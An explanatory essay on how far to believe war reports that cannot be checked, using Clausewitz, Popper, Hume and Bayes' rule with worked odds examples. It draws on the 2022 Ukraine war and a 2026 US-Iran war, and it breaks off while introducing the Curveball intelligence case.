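# How much to believe war reports that cannot be checked, and why early predictions of collapse have failed

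## Why can so many war reports not be checked?

A war report is any public statement about what has happened in a war, whether it comes from an army, a government, a journalist, a witness or an analyst. Outsiders cannot verify or refute many of these reports when they appear, though they may be able to later, because armies close off the ground where they fight, keep their own losses secret and hold most of the records that would settle a dispute. Voters and foreign governments still have to form a view, because decisions about weapons, sanctions and refugees come up long before historians get into the archives. How much to believe in the meantime is a question in epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, and soldiers have been writing about it for at least two centuries.

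### Clausewitz and the fog of war

The Prussian officer and military theorist Carl von Clausewitz (1780–1831) gave a short chapter to information in his main book, *On War*, which was published after his death. By information he meant everything an army knows about the enemy and his country. He wrote that much of it is contradictory, more of it is false, and most of it is doubtful. He thought the textbook advice to trust only certain information was useless, because a commander who followed it would have almost nothing to go on. Instead, he wrote, the commander must be guided by "the law of probability."

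Clausewitz thought an officer was lucky when reports contradicted one another, because the contradiction made him examine them. An inexperienced officer is in more danger when each new report confirms the last and adds detail, until he acts on information that consists entirely of lies, exaggerations and errors. Fear makes this worse, since people believe bad news more readily than good and make it sound worse as they pass it on.

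Clausewitz's claim that "most reports are false" is an old soldier's judgement, not a measured rate. Its scope is also unclear, because the German word he used can mean intelligence, information, reports or news, as the publisher Pen & Sword points out. He was advising a commander who must decide within hours, and told him to lean from fear towards hope and hold to his first conviction, which "will in the end prove true". That advice may steady a general in the middle of a battle, but someone who follows a war from a distance and has time to wait would learn from it only how to ignore bad news.

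The phrase "fog of war" is not Clausewitz's, although people often credit him with it. *The fog-horn of war*, from Geographical Imaginations, gives his nearest sentence, where he wrote that three quarters of the things on which action in war depends lie in a fog of uncertainty. Elsewhere he compared planning in war to working in twilight, where fog or moonshine makes things look larger and stranger than they are. By that comparison, bad information distorts what commanders see as well as hiding things from them.

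The American poet McDonald Clarke used the exact words "fog of war" in 1836 in verses on the battle of Bunker Hill, apparently for the smoke over the ramparts. The military term owes more to Colonel Lonsdale Hale, a British engineer officer. Shapiro (2007), in *More Re*, a posting to a mailing list on the history of words, traced a notice in *The Times* of 24 March 1896 for Hale's lecture "The Fog of War" at Aldershot, an army town in southern England. Hale meant a commander's ignorance of where the enemy was and, quite often, of where his own men were. By the First World War the phrase also covered the ignorance of civilians. Lighter (2007), in *Fog of War*, quotes a magazine writer of February 1915 who took the phrase from the London newspapers and recalled several days when people knew only that a big battle was on.

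Better technology has not lifted the fog of war for that second group. Van der Hoeven (2024), in a Dutch military journal, recalls the hope at the start of this century that the information revolution would do so, but observes that disinformation grew along with information.

The phrase "fog of war" has also become an excuse. The Bulwark's *The 'Fog of War' Is No Excuse* quotes the US defence secretary, who used it to explain why he had seen no survivors after a missile hit a boat. He was describing only what he saw on a screen. Other people or recordings may have caught more, so there may have been survivors he did not see.

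### What would settle a claim, and when

How long a claim stays uncheckable depends largely on what kind of claim it is. The waits below are rough orders of magnitude.

| Kind of claim | Example | What would verify it | Usual wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event | A missile hit a power station | Images of the damage, debris, witnesses who do not know each other | Hours to weeks; months where nobody can visit |
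| Control of a place | The army has taken the town | Datable footage of its troops moving about freely there | Days to weeks |
| A count | The enemy lost 900 men | Names, burials, pension files, captured or leaked records | Years, and sometimes only an estimate |
| Responsibility | The other side fired the missile | Weapon fragments, flight path, orders, target files | Months to years |
| Intentions and morale | Their soldiers no longer want to fight | Orders, diaries, intercepted calls, archives | Years to decades, often in part |
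| A forecast | The capital will fall within a month | The calendar, if the forecast has a date and a clear outcome | Until the date |

The war between the United States and Iran, which began in February 2026, provides examples for several rows. Whether a missile struck a pipeline is one of the simplest questions in a war, and satellites can photograph the damage. Even so, it took months to establish the full pattern of strikes. *Iran Has Deliberately Struck Dozens Critical Infrastructure Sites Across The Gulf* (International Business Times, 2026) describes a Reuters investigation, published in October, that used satellite images and interviews to document damage in seven Gulf countries.

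Responsibility is harder to check because it depends on whose weapon it was, what the people who chose the target believed, and whether the law makes the result a crime. On 28 February, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. International Business Times' *A UN Report Said The US Likely Committed A War Crime* (2026) gives a toll of at least 157 dead, 123 of them children aged between six and 13. Only in September did a UN report conclude that the United States had likely committed a war crime, and the State Department disputed it. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) traces the strike to an intelligence record that nobody had adequately updated after the site changed. Fragments may show whose weapon it was within days, but finding out what the people who chose the target believed requires files that only the attacker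 holds, and deciding whether the strike was a crime also requires a legal judgement.

Some reports from this war remain unresolved. At the end of November 2026 a newspaper reported that Iran had used Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, to target American troops. According to International Business Times' *Musk's SpaceX Says Post Story Claiming Iran Used Starlink to Target U.S. Troops* (2026), SpaceX called the story false and the paper stood by it. Part of SpaceX's denial was about what the company itself knew, that it had "no evidence either internally or from the Pentagon". Any records that could settle the matter are with SpaceX, the Pentagon or Iran, and outsiders cannot see them.

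### Uncheckable, lost for good, or unfalsifiable

War reports can be uncheckable for three different reasons, though people tend to lump them together and say "nobody can know". The Starlink story can't be checked yet, but a leak or an inquiry could settle it next year. In other cases the evidence will never be available, because the witnesses are dead, the building has burned or nobody wrote the number down. And some claims would be untestable even if every archive opened, because their wording, or the way people defend them, lets them fit any finding.

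*Ukraine Situation Report 2022/03/04* (2022), a blog post from the second week of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, describes a forecast that could probably never be checked. Ukrainian troops were receiving Javelins, fragile anti-tank weapons that cost over $200,000 for a launcher and one missile. The blogger would have liked to publish a falsifiable forecast of how many Ukrainian soldiers would break theirs by accident, but "we will probably never know for sure".

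There is still an exact number. It cannot exceed the number of soldiers who handled a Javelin, it is very unlikely to be zero, and someone who knew how often troops break such equipment could give sensible odds that it is above fifty. Whether a claim is true depends on what happened, even if the evidence is later lost. A probability expresses how strongly the available evidence supports the claim, so a person can assign one without any prospect of finding out whether the claim is true. The same goes for the Starlink story.

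Unfalsifiable claims need a different treatment, and discussions of them usually start with the philosopher Karl Popper. In *Popper's Account of Scientific Theories*, an extract from his book *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1962) recalls that his friends in Vienna in 1919 admired the theories of Marx, Freud and the psychologist Alfred Adler for explaining everything. Popper described to Adler a child whose case did not seem to fit Adler's theory. Adler explained it at once, without having seen the child, and said he was sure because of his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that Adler would presumably now count this case as part of that experience.

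Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that stars near the sun would appear slightly out of place during an eclipse. Photographs showing no shift would have refuted it. Popper concluded that a good theory rules out certain events, and that it is a flaw in a theory if no conceivable event could refute it.

Popper (1991) insisted that falsifiability depends only on the logical structure of a statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Science and Pseudo-Science* (2008) explains that a statement can therefore be falsifiable even if nobody can falsify it in practice. By this test, "Soldiers broke forty Javelins" is falsifiable, unlike a slogan, because it rules out other counts, such as forty-one.

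"The operation is going to plan" rules out very little when nobody outside the general staff has seen the plan. If the army takes the city, it can say that was the plan, and if it turns back, it can say the advance was a feint. "The regime is on the brink" has a similar weakness, since a government can survive for decades without clearly proving the claim wrong. "The regime will fall", with no date, resembles "unicorns exist", an example in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. Finding a unicorn would prove that sentence true, but failing to find one can't refute it, just as a regime's survival so far can't refute the prediction that it will fall.

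Some reports cannot be checked because their wording is vague, which can often be fixed by making the claim more specific. Eleven months after Iranian forces put down protests with heavy machine guns and snipers, International Business Times' *The Iranian Regime Actually Got Close to Falling During January's Uprising* (2026) relayed the claim in its title. "Close to falling" could mean many things. If it means that named units refused orders, or that leaders prepared to flee, documents and defectors could one day confirm or refute it.

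Whether a claim can be checked depends as much on how the speaker defends it as on how it is worded. A speaker may predict that a city will fall by Friday, which can be tested, and then explain on Saturday that Friday was only the end of the first phase. Popper called this a "conventionalist twist", which is always possible but always reduces the claim's content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* quotes his precaution, which was to decide beforehand which observations would count as a refutation. Clausewitz's commander, sure that his first conviction will prove true, has not decided this.

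Popper's criterion tests whether a report could be shown to be false, not whether it is true. The philosopher Larry Laudan objected that it treats every crank whose assertions are demonstrably false as scientific. In war, an absurdly inflated count of enemy aircraft is likewise falsifiable. A claim worded too vaguely to be falsified may still be true, since a regime described as "on the brink" may really be about to fall.

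Refutation is less certain in practice than in logic, because the observation that seems to refute a claim may be mistaken. Popper compared accepting such an observation to a jury's verdict, which jurors reach by agreed rules and a later court can overturn. The UN finding on Minab has roughly the same status as such a verdict.

The prior is the probability a person gives to a claim before taking a new report into account. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the report if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A report that cannot be checked can still have a high ratio if its source would be very unlikely to issue it unless it were true. It should then change a reader's opinion by an amount that can be calculated from the prior and the ratio. If a claim fits every outcome equally well, each later event has a ratio of one and leaves the reader's opinion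 unchanged.

### How reports go wrong, with and without lying

How much to believe a report therefore depends largely on how easily it could have arisen if it were false. Often a false report can arise without anyone lying. On 1 July 1916, the first day of the battle of the Somme, British telephone lines ended at the edge of no man's land. The military historian John Keegan, quoted in Geographical Imaginations, describes parties of men vanishing almost within sight of their own trenches while their generals waited for news.

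To track its infantry, the army planned for aircraft to fly low and sound a klaxon, the infantry to light red flares in reply, and the crew to mark the flares on a map. This worked in practice flights. But according to the pilot Cecil Lewis, the men would not light flares under fire, because a flare drew enemy fire at once. Reports therefore stopped coming from the places where the fighting was going badly, so even a map that marked every flare correctly would have given a misleading picture of the battle.

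Haste and confusion cause similar problems. Clausewitz's officer has to act while reports arrive one after another, and an editor on deadline is not much better off. Outdated records can also lead honest people to make false claims. Anyone who relied on the old record of the Minab site could have sincerely called the school a military target.

Governments at war also lie to keep up morale at home, win allies, deter attackers and mislead the enemy. The undated article *Fog of War* even calls censorship and camouflage the real war and bullets secondary.

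A government may exaggerate the enemy's strength when it asks for weapons and understate it to reassure its own soldiers. A reader therefore cannot correct for propaganda by reducing every figure by a fixed share, and has to ask whom each statement was for. A statement made for such a purpose can still be true, since armies also publish truths that help them.

The March 2022 blog post passed on a Ukrainian claim that double agents inside the FSB, Russia's security service, had foiled three attempts to kill President Zelensky in a single week. If the claim was true, publishing it risked exposing the agents. But it would have encouraged Moscow to distrust the FSB even if it was false. Ukraine therefore had a reason to make the claim whether or not the plots existed, so the announcement alone is weak evidence that they did.

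On 1 March 2022, Josh Marshall warned readers sympathetic to Ukraine in *Retain a Healthy Skepticism* (Talking Points Memo) that "even the good guys lie" in wartime. He added that chaos also produces honest errors, and that lies and errors sometimes mix. A soldier who sees a tank burning may sincerely report that his unit destroyed it, three other units may report the same tank, and a ministry that wants a high total has little reason to check for duplicates.

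## How much should one uncheckable report change a belief?

An army that wants to look successful will announce victories it has not won, but it will also announce the ones it has. Someone who reads such an announcement before anybody can check it has to decide how far to move towards believing it. Bayes' rule, which takes its name from the eighteenth-century English clergyman Thomas Bayes, gives the size of that move. The rule is simplest in odds. A probability of 30% is the same as odds of 3 to 7, because the claim is true in three cases for every seven in which it is false. The rule is:

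odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The odds before the report express the prior probability in another form. To apply the rule, someone still has to estimate the two probabilities in the likelihood ratio.

### A town that may have fallen

Suppose an army has been attacking a town for a week. Based on the fighting so far, a reader puts the probability that the town has fallen at 30%. If the attackers hold the town, there is a 95% chance that they will announce its capture by evening. If they don't hold it, there is still a 60% chance that they will announce its capture, because commanders exaggerate and sometimes mistake the outskirts for the centre.

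A reader thinks there is a 30% chance that the attackers have taken a town, and that evening the attackers announce that they have. If the chance of this announcement is 95% when the town has been taken and 60% when it hasn't, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.6, or about 1.58. Multiplying the prior odds of 3/7 by this ratio gives odds of about 0.68, so the probability rises from 30% to about 40%.

Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 towns in this position, 300 have fallen, and the attackers announce the capture of 285 of them. The other 700 are holding out, but the attackers announce the capture of 420 of them. That makes 705 announcements, of which 285 are true.

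If the attackers say nothing, the town is probably still holding out. They stay silent about only 15 of the 300 fallen towns but about 280 of the 700 others, so the probability that the town has fallen drops to 15 in 295, or about 5%.

Now suppose the defenders' government admits that the town has fallen. Governments are slow to admit losses, so assume that if the town has fallen, the probability of an admission by evening is 0.5. If the town has not fallen, the probability is 0.02, since headquarters might have lost contact with the garrison and assumed the worst. The likelihood ratio is 25, so an admission raises the reader's probability that the town has fallen from 30% to about 91%.

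| What happens by evening | Probability if the town has fallen | Probability if it has not | Likelihood ratio | The reader's 30% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers announce the capture | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.58 | 40% |
| Attackers say nothing | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.125 | 5% |
| Defenders admit the loss | 0.50 | 0.02 | 25 | 91% |
| Defenders do not admit it | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 18% |

Each row starts again from 30%. A reader who hears from both armies can multiply the two ratios only if neither army's statement depended on the other's.

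The attackers' announcement raises the reader's belief by only ten points because, although they almost always announce a real capture, they also often announce captures that have not happened. An announcement from an army that rarely made them could be much stronger evidence. If the army announced one real capture in ten and one imaginary capture in a hundred, the ratio would be 10, and its announcement would raise the reader's belief from 30% to 81%.

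A report should not change a reader's belief in a claim if the report would be equally likely whether the claim was true or false. In March 2022, readers of an online forum discussed a rally in Russia that had reportedly drawn 200,000 people in support of the war in Ukraine. One of them would have expected such a rally whether 95% of Russians hated the war or 95% supported it, and concluded that the rally was not evidence about public opinion. The same reader took the small size of the protests against the war as weak evidence that the government was secure, because the protests would probably have grown if most Russians had strongly opposed the war.

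Newspapers often say they could not independently verify a claim. This describes how much checking they have done, and the claim's likelihood ratio may still be 1.58 or 25. A reader who ignores every unverified report treats them all as having a ratio of one. In the example, after the defenders had admitted the town's fall, that reader would still put the probability that it had fallen at 30%.

### Evidence has to be able to go both ways

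Before evening, there is a 70.5% chance that the attackers will announce a capture, which would raise the reader's belief to 40.4%, and a 29.5% chance that they will stay silent, which would lower it to 5.1%. The average of the two results, weighted by their chances, is 0.705 × 40.4% + 0.295 × 5.1%, or 30%, which is the reader's starting belief.

This holds whatever the numbers are, because the probability that the town has fallen and the attackers announce it, plus the probability that it has fallen and they do not, must equal the probability that it has fallen. So the average of the beliefs a person might hold after looking at the evidence, weighted by how likely each is, equals the belief the person holds now. This is a case of the law of iterated expectations, and a more recent name for it is conservation of expected evidence.

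A reader who is nearly sure of hearing some piece of good news should therefore raise their belief only a little if it comes and lower it a lot if it does not. The admission, by contrast, has only a 16.4% chance of happening, so it can raise belief by 61 points, while each evening without one lowers belief by only 12 points.

The rule also shows why it is a mistake, and a common one in wartime, to treat every possible outcome as confirmation of a belief. In February 1942 Earl Warren, then attorney general of California, told a congressional committee that the absence of sabotage by Japanese Americans was an ominous sign, because it suggested that they were waiting to act together. If the absence of sabotage made a secret plan more likely, then an act of sabotage would have had to make one less likely. Hardly anyone who shared Warren's fears would have accepted that, because they would have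 seen sabotage as confirmation too. Readers make the same mistake if they take a government's denial of heavy losses as proof of a cover-up but would also have taken an admission as proof of the losses.

### Admissions against interest

The admission in the example is strong evidence because a government has little reason to announce a defeat that has not happened. The philosopher David Hume, in his 1748 chapter *Of Miracles*, advised readers to distrust any report that "favours the passion of the reporter", including one that glorifies the reporter's country. Bayes' rule also supports giving more weight to a report that harms the reporter, because people seldom invent such reports.

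Julius Caesar defeated Pompey at the battle of Pharsalus in 48 BC. Hume also asked how anyone could now tell who had won if each side had claimed victory and its historians had repeated the claim. Each side would have claimed victory whether it had won or lost, so neither claim would be much evidence. A Pompeian historian's admission of defeat would have been stronger evidence than any number of victory claims from Caesar's admirers.

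However, a government that is asking its allies for weapons may gain from admitting that a town has fallen or is about to. If this increases the chance of a false admission from 0.02 to 0.2, the ratio falls from 25 to 2.5, and the admission raises the reader's belief only to about 52%. A defender might also announce a retreat to draw the attackers into a trap, though this is probably rare, partly because the defender's own soldiers and civilians hear the announcement too.

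### Hume and improbable events

How strongly a reader should believe a claim after one report also depends on how improbable the event was beforehand. Hume argued that testimony could establish a miracle only if the falsehood of the testimony would be even more miraculous. In terms of odds, a report makes a claim more likely than not only if its likelihood ratio is greater than the prior odds against the claim. The odds against the town's fall were 7 to 3, or 2.33. The attackers' report has a likelihood ratio of 1.58, which is below that threshold, while the defenders' report has a ratio of 25, which is well above it.

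Suppose the report is that a country's capital fell on the first day of the war, and the reader had given that a probability of 1%. The odds against it are 99 to 1, so a report that is 25 times as likely if the capital fell as if it did not raises the probability only to about 20%. Hume quotes a Roman saying about Cato, a statesman known for his honesty: "I should not believe such a story were it told me by Cato."

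The ratio varies from one event to another. Headquarters may easily lose touch with one small garrison, but it would hardly ever announce the loss of its own capital by mistake. If the chance of that mistake were one in 10,000, and the chance that headquarters would admit a real loss were still 0.5, the ratio would be 5,000 and the reader should be about 98% sure that the capital had fallen. An astonishing claim needs strong evidence, but a single statement is sometimes strong enough if it is very unlikely to be made falsely.

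One of Hume's own examples shows the danger in his rule. An Indian prince refused to believe the first accounts he heard of frost. Hume thought he "reasoned justly", since he had only known a hot climate, but the prince was wrong. Hume considered frost unfamiliar to the prince, not miraculous, and allowed that very strong testimony should have convinced him. Someone who has only seen slow wars is in the same position when the first reports arrive that an army has collapsed in a few days.

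Hume also imagined that all historians agreed that Queen Elizabeth died on 1 January 1600, reappeared after a month in the grave, and governed England for three more years. He would have concluded that she had never died, rather than believe in a resurrection, because "the knavery and folly of men are such common phenomena". Similarly, if an army announces that it has killed an enemy general and he gives a speech on television a month later, people rightly conclude that the announcement was false, or that the footage is old or forged.

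Most war reports concern ordinary events, and for these Hume's remarks on gossip are more useful. He wrote that in country districts, when two young people of the same rank have met twice, the neighbours say they are engaged. Sensible people wait for better evidence, because neighbours enjoy spreading such news whether or not it is true. People spread rumours that the enemy's president is gravely ill for much the same reason.

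### True statements that mislead

The attackers can also mislead people without inventing a capture, by choosing which true statements to publish. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a salesman who may say only true things about a closed box that may contain a diamond, but need not say everything he knows. If there are enough signs to choose from, he can always find some that point to a diamond, so his customer cannot count the signs he mentions as if she had found them herself.

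Yudkowsky's main example is a coin that lands heads either two times in three or one time in three, with both equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. Yudkowsky's answer is that the probability that the coin favours heads could be almost anything, because it depends on how the speaker chose which flips to mention. Three possible methods give very different answers:

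- The speaker decided beforehand to report flips four, six and nine, whatever they were. Each head doubles the odds, so three heads make them 8 to 1, and the probability is 89%.
- The speaker reports every head and leaves out the tails. The other seven flips must then have been tails, the odds are 1 to 16, and the probability is 6%.
- The speaker wants people to think the coin favours heads, and names any three heads if there are at least three. A coin that favours heads gives him three almost every time, but a coin that favours tails does so 70% of the time. The probability is 59%.

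A defence ministry that publishes three videos of burning enemy tanks has usually picked them to persuade people that its side is winning. The videos may all be genuine, but in a battle with hundreds of tanks, a losing army could probably find three as well. Such videos are therefore only slightly more likely to appear if the ministry's side is winning. They would be much stronger evidence if somebody had chosen three stretches of front beforehand and published whatever happened there.

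Yudkowsky compares this with the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle named after an American game show host. A contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a prize. The host then opens another door and shows an empty room. If he always opens an unpicked door with an empty room behind it, switching to the remaining door wins two times in three. If he opens a door only when the contestant has already picked the right one, switching always loses. The empty room looks the same in both cases, so the contestant needs to know what the host would have done otherwise. A press officer who takes journalists to see an undamaged district poses a similar problem. If he was free to choose and would always have chosen an undamaged district, the journalists learn almost nothing about the rest of the city from the visit. They may even have reason to worry about any district he steered them away from.

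The usual remedy is to hear both sides. A court lets two biased lawyers compete because, in theory, one of them will have a motive to present each piece of evidence. Yudkowsky thinks this works almost as well as a single honest inquirer when there are two possible answers, and less well when there are many. In a war, both armies may also want to hide the same fact, such as a local truce that neither has authorised.

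Sometimes a reader cannot see the other side's reports. One commenter in *Ukraine Post 2 Options*, an online discussion from March 2022, was a reader in Germany whose internet provider had blocked RT, the Russian state broadcaster, after the European Union banned it. Even if very little on RT was worth believing, what the broadcaster left out and what it occasionally conceded were evidence that a reader without access could not notice.

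Yudkowsky also warns against using selection as an excuse to ignore unwelcome evidence. A person who has followed a dispute for months already knows roughly what each side has to offer. When the side she dislikes presents an uncomfortable fact, its choice to do so does not suggest that it has others in reserve, and she still has to deal with the fact.

### When silence is informative

In the town example, silence was stronger evidence than the announcement. Economists have studied when and why a party's silence reveals what it is hiding. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses the example of a seller with a box that might hold anything from zero to 100 apples. The seller knows the number, the law forbids lying, and the buyer can count the apples afterwards.

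If the seller says nothing, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty. If it held three apples, the seller could have said "at least three" and got a better price. If he says "at least six", there must be exactly six, because if there were seven, he would have said seven. So the buyer assumes the lowest number that fits what the seller said. A seller who expects this does best to state the exact number.

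Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) describes a game in which a salesman may conceal facts but may not misreport them. Milgrom found that the buyer's best response is "extreme skepticism" about anything the salesman withholds, and that the salesman then discloses everything relevant. This assumes that the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something.

The same reasoning can work in war when its conditions roughly hold. Suppose an army has posted footage of its flag over the town hall within hours of every earlier capture, and anyone can match the buildings to old photographs. If it then claims a new town but posts no footage, readers have good reason to doubt the claim, and more reason each day that none appears.

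Those conditions fail in war, though. Grossman's seller would lose his sale or his money as soon as the buyer opened the box, but years may pass before anyone proves that an army lied. By then the war may be over, the lie will have served its purpose, and a general who invented a victory may have received a medal for it.

An army may also say nothing because it does not know what has happened. The British generals waiting for news on the first day of the Somme were in this position. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* uses the case of a seller whose quality test sometimes gives no clear result. If the seller learns that the product is bad, he can keep quiet, and buyers cannot distinguish him from a seller whose test was unclear. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* lists Dye (1985) and Jung and Kwon (1988) among the early models of this problem.

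An army may also keep good news secret. If it has just taken a town, it may want the enemy to go on shelling the wrong streets. Disclosure could then hurt the army, a problem Grossman's seller never has to consider. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) presents a study that explains the silence of companies, politicians and defendants in court by their uncertainty about what the audience wants to hear. A war ministry speaks to several audiences at once and knows that its voters, its allies and its enemy want different things, so a statement that pleases one may alarm another.

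These failures change the numbers in the example. If the attackers kept quiet about real captures 30% of the time, because of secrecy or confusion, silence would have a likelihood ratio of 0.3 to 0.4, or 0.75, and would lower the reader's belief from 30% to 24% rather than to 5%. How much silence should lower belief therefore depends on how regularly the army has announced its captures and on whether it could have made an announcement this time.

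Even when all the economists' conditions hold, people do not draw the full conclusion from silence. In laboratory experiments reported in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015), one player received a secret number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or stay silent, but not lie. The other player then guessed the number. The first player earned more if the guess was high, and the second if it was accurate. About 95% of the players with a 4 or a 5 revealed it, but most of those with a 2 kept quiet. Keeping quiet earned them more, because the guessers took silence to mean a higher number than it usually did.

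The guessers became properly sceptical only when they learned the true number after every round and also took turns in the other role. They did not become so over 45 rounds without that feedback. Newspaper readers seldom get such feedback, since the truth about what an army left out of a report may emerge years later, if at all. Most readers of war news therefore probably give too little weight to what an army leaves out.

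### The dispute among readers in 2022

In March 2022, people following the war in Ukraine on the forum where they had discussed the Russian rally disagreed about whether any of this could help them. One reader argued that everyone involved had strong and reasonable motives for propaganda, which made it nearly impossible to get accurate information about a war still in progress. This reader thought people needed a more fundamental kind of evidence but did not yet know where to find it. Another asked why they couldn't weight the sources according to the evidence and revise any weight that turned out to be wrong.

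The sceptical reader's model was the German tank problem. During the Second World War, Allied statisticians used the serial numbers on captured German tanks to estimate how many Germany was building. If the numbers run upwards from one and the captures are random, the highest number seen is probably a little below the total. The usual estimate divides the highest number by the count of captured tanks, adds the result to the highest number, and subtracts one. Five captured tanks with a highest number of 60 suggest a total of 60 + 60/5 − 1 = 71. The reader put the statisticians' estimates at about 50 times more accurate than those of conventional intelligence.

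Serial numbers were good evidence because no German official had chosen which ones the Allies would see. This supports the sceptic's worry about official statements, but it also supports the reply, because the statisticians succeeded by asking how each piece of evidence had reached them and weighting it accordingly.

Sceptics were right that public reports left many important questions unanswered. Columbia Journalism Review described readers who had more information than they could absorb but still lacked the key details. It cited an example from the Bloomberg journalist Marc Champion, in which analysts quickly saw that a Russian column north of Kyiv had dispersed but found it harder to say what that meant. Satellite images could show where the vehicles were, but analysts could not have learned much about the column's orders from public statements, however they weighted them.

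But sources with a motive for propaganda can still differ in reliability. In *A war of information*, an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, Putterman (2022) found that Ukraine's government had also shared misleading content to raise morale and win support. The researchers she cited thought its efforts were minor compared with the disinformation campaign Russia had been running for years. A reader who responded that "both sides lie" would have given the same ratio to two sources with different records.

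Even a biased source may provide some evidence. Rytkönen (2022), in *On navigating the Russian information environment*, discussed a 28 February poll by a state-owned Russian polling centre, which reported that 68% of people supported the "special military operation", 22% did not and 10% were undecided. She saw good reason to distrust such figures but thought the Russian public was clearly divided. The 22% is partly an admission against interest, because a state-owned pollster had little motive to invent opponents of the war. The 68% is much weaker evidence, because some people will have given the safe answer.

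The forum's readers also considered comparing each such poll with the last. If the pressure on respondents stays the same, a fall in reported support should mean a fall in real support, even if both polls overstate it. One reader objected that people also respond to the repression they expect in future, which may change at the same time as opinion. So during a worsening crackdown, a drop in reported support would still be striking, but a rise would be very weak evidence that real support had risen.

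The sceptic was asking for accurate knowledge, and the person who replied was offering only an estimate. A reader who ends at 40% does not know whether the town has fallen, but 40% is a better basis for a decision than the 100% of someone who believes the announcement or the 0% of someone who assumes the attackers always lie.

### Are the probabilities invented?

The 0.95, 0.6 and 0.02 in the example are made up, so the objection that the results only look scientific is partly right. No reader of war news could justify choosing 43% over 40%.

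People who avoid numbers still have to make the same judgements. Someone who says "they would say that, wouldn't they?" is claiming that the army would be nearly as likely to report the capture if it hadn't happened as if it had. Writing these probabilities down as 0.6 and 0.95 lets another person object that this army has invented too few captures to justify the 0.6, and the two can then argue about its record.

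People who disagree about the inputs will disagree about the town, but nearly all of them should learn more from the defenders' admission than from the attackers' announcement. With a prior of 20%, the announcement raises the probability to 28% and the admission raises it to 86%. With a prior of 40%, the figures are 51% and 94%. Even if false admissions were two and a half times as common as the example supposes, an admission would raise a 20% prior to 71%.

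For some armies, the inputs can be estimated from past reports. Hume thought that all trust in testimony rests on experience of how often reports have matched the facts. Converting the share of an army's announcements that proved true into a likelihood ratio also requires knowing how often the towns it attacked had fallen. Suppose that 60% of the captures an army announced were real, and that half of the towns it attacked had fallen by the time of the announcement. The announcements moved the odds from 1 to 1 up to 3 to 2, so the ratio was 1.5. If the army nearly always took the towns it attacked, the same 60% would mean that its announcements were evidence against a capture.

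Where nobody has kept a record of a source's accuracy, a reader can make a rough check by finding a past mistake and seeing how the source dealt with it. *How I evaluate sources* (The Weekly Sift, 2023) describes doing this with an unfamiliar site that claimed Russia was winning the war. If a site has corrected itself before, readers have some reason to expect it to correct false reports before long.

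Giving a percentage instead of saying "I have my doubts" also makes it possible to check a person's judgement later. If someone gives 40% to each of fifty claims, about twenty should turn out to be true. In early 2022 Astral Codex Ten's *Ukraine Warcasting* collected predictions about the war from prediction markets, where people bet on future events, and anyone can now compare those percentages with what happened.

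The method is least reliable when an army changes its habits. A ratio based on a year of careless exaggeration will mislead readers if the army then appoints an honest spokesman, and an army known for honesty can use that reputation to get one important lie believed. Readers cannot predict such a change from past reports, so even a well-founded ratio should have a wide margin of error.

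## When does further evidence corroborate a report?

After an army makes a claim, newspapers often repeat it, foreign officials comment on it and people post videos. How much this further evidence supports the claim depends on how likely it was to appear after the announcement even if the claim was false.

Suppose a reader gives a claim a probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and each report of it has a likelihood ratio of 3. After one report the odds are 3 to 4 and the probability is 43%. After two the odds are 9 to 4, or 69%, and after five the probability is 98%. This multiplication works only if the reports are independent, meaning that the appearance of one does not make the others more likely, whether the claim is true or false. If five newspapers sent reporters to the same army briefing and printed what they heard, four of the reports would have appeared whether the army was right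 or wrong, so the probability should still be 43%.

Outsiders often cannot tell whether the second newspaper checked the story itself or copied the first. Suppose that a newspaper that checks for itself prints a true claim 60% of the time and a false one 20% of the time, and that there is an even chance that the second newspaper copied the first. The second newspaper will then print the story 80% of the time if the claim is true and 60% of the time if it is false. The ratio between these two probabilities is 1.33, compared with 3 for a newspaper known to check for itself. The second report therefore moves the reader from 43% to 50% instead of 69%, which is just over a quarter of the increase that an independent report would have produced.

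Circular reporting, in which several reports look independent but go back to one source, is easiest to spot through shared mistakes. Editors of ancient texts assume that two manuscripts with the same odd error descend from the same copy, and the same reasoning applies to two news stories that misspell a village in the same way. Agreement on a detail that is hard to guess can instead corroborate a report. Suppose two refugees who have never met name the same building, out of twenty in the street, as the one the soldiers used. If they had invented their answers, they would have had about one chance in twenty of agreeing, provided they had not heard the same rumour.

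An official's confirmation can also be weaker evidence than it seems. In March 2022 Russia said that it had fired a hypersonic missile at a Ukrainian munitions store, and CNN soon reported that US officials had confirmed this. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, an anonymous defence official then told reporters that the United States had not independently confirmed Russia's claim.

Sometimes an army makes sure that no second source exists. The Associated Press reporters Mstyslav Chernov and Evgeniy Maloletka were the last international journalists in besieged Mariupol, and Ukrainian soldiers got them out partly for fear that Russia would capture them and make them publicly disown their work. A careful reader would have learned almost nothing from such a retraction, since captors could have extracted it whether the reports were true or false.

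### Curveball

In February 2003 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, told the UN Security Council that Iraq had mobile factories for biological weapons, and he cited four human sources. The most important was an Iraqi chemical engineer in Germany, code-named Curveball. German intelligence interviewed him and passed his accounts to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which issued almost 100 reports based on them between January 2000 and September 2001.

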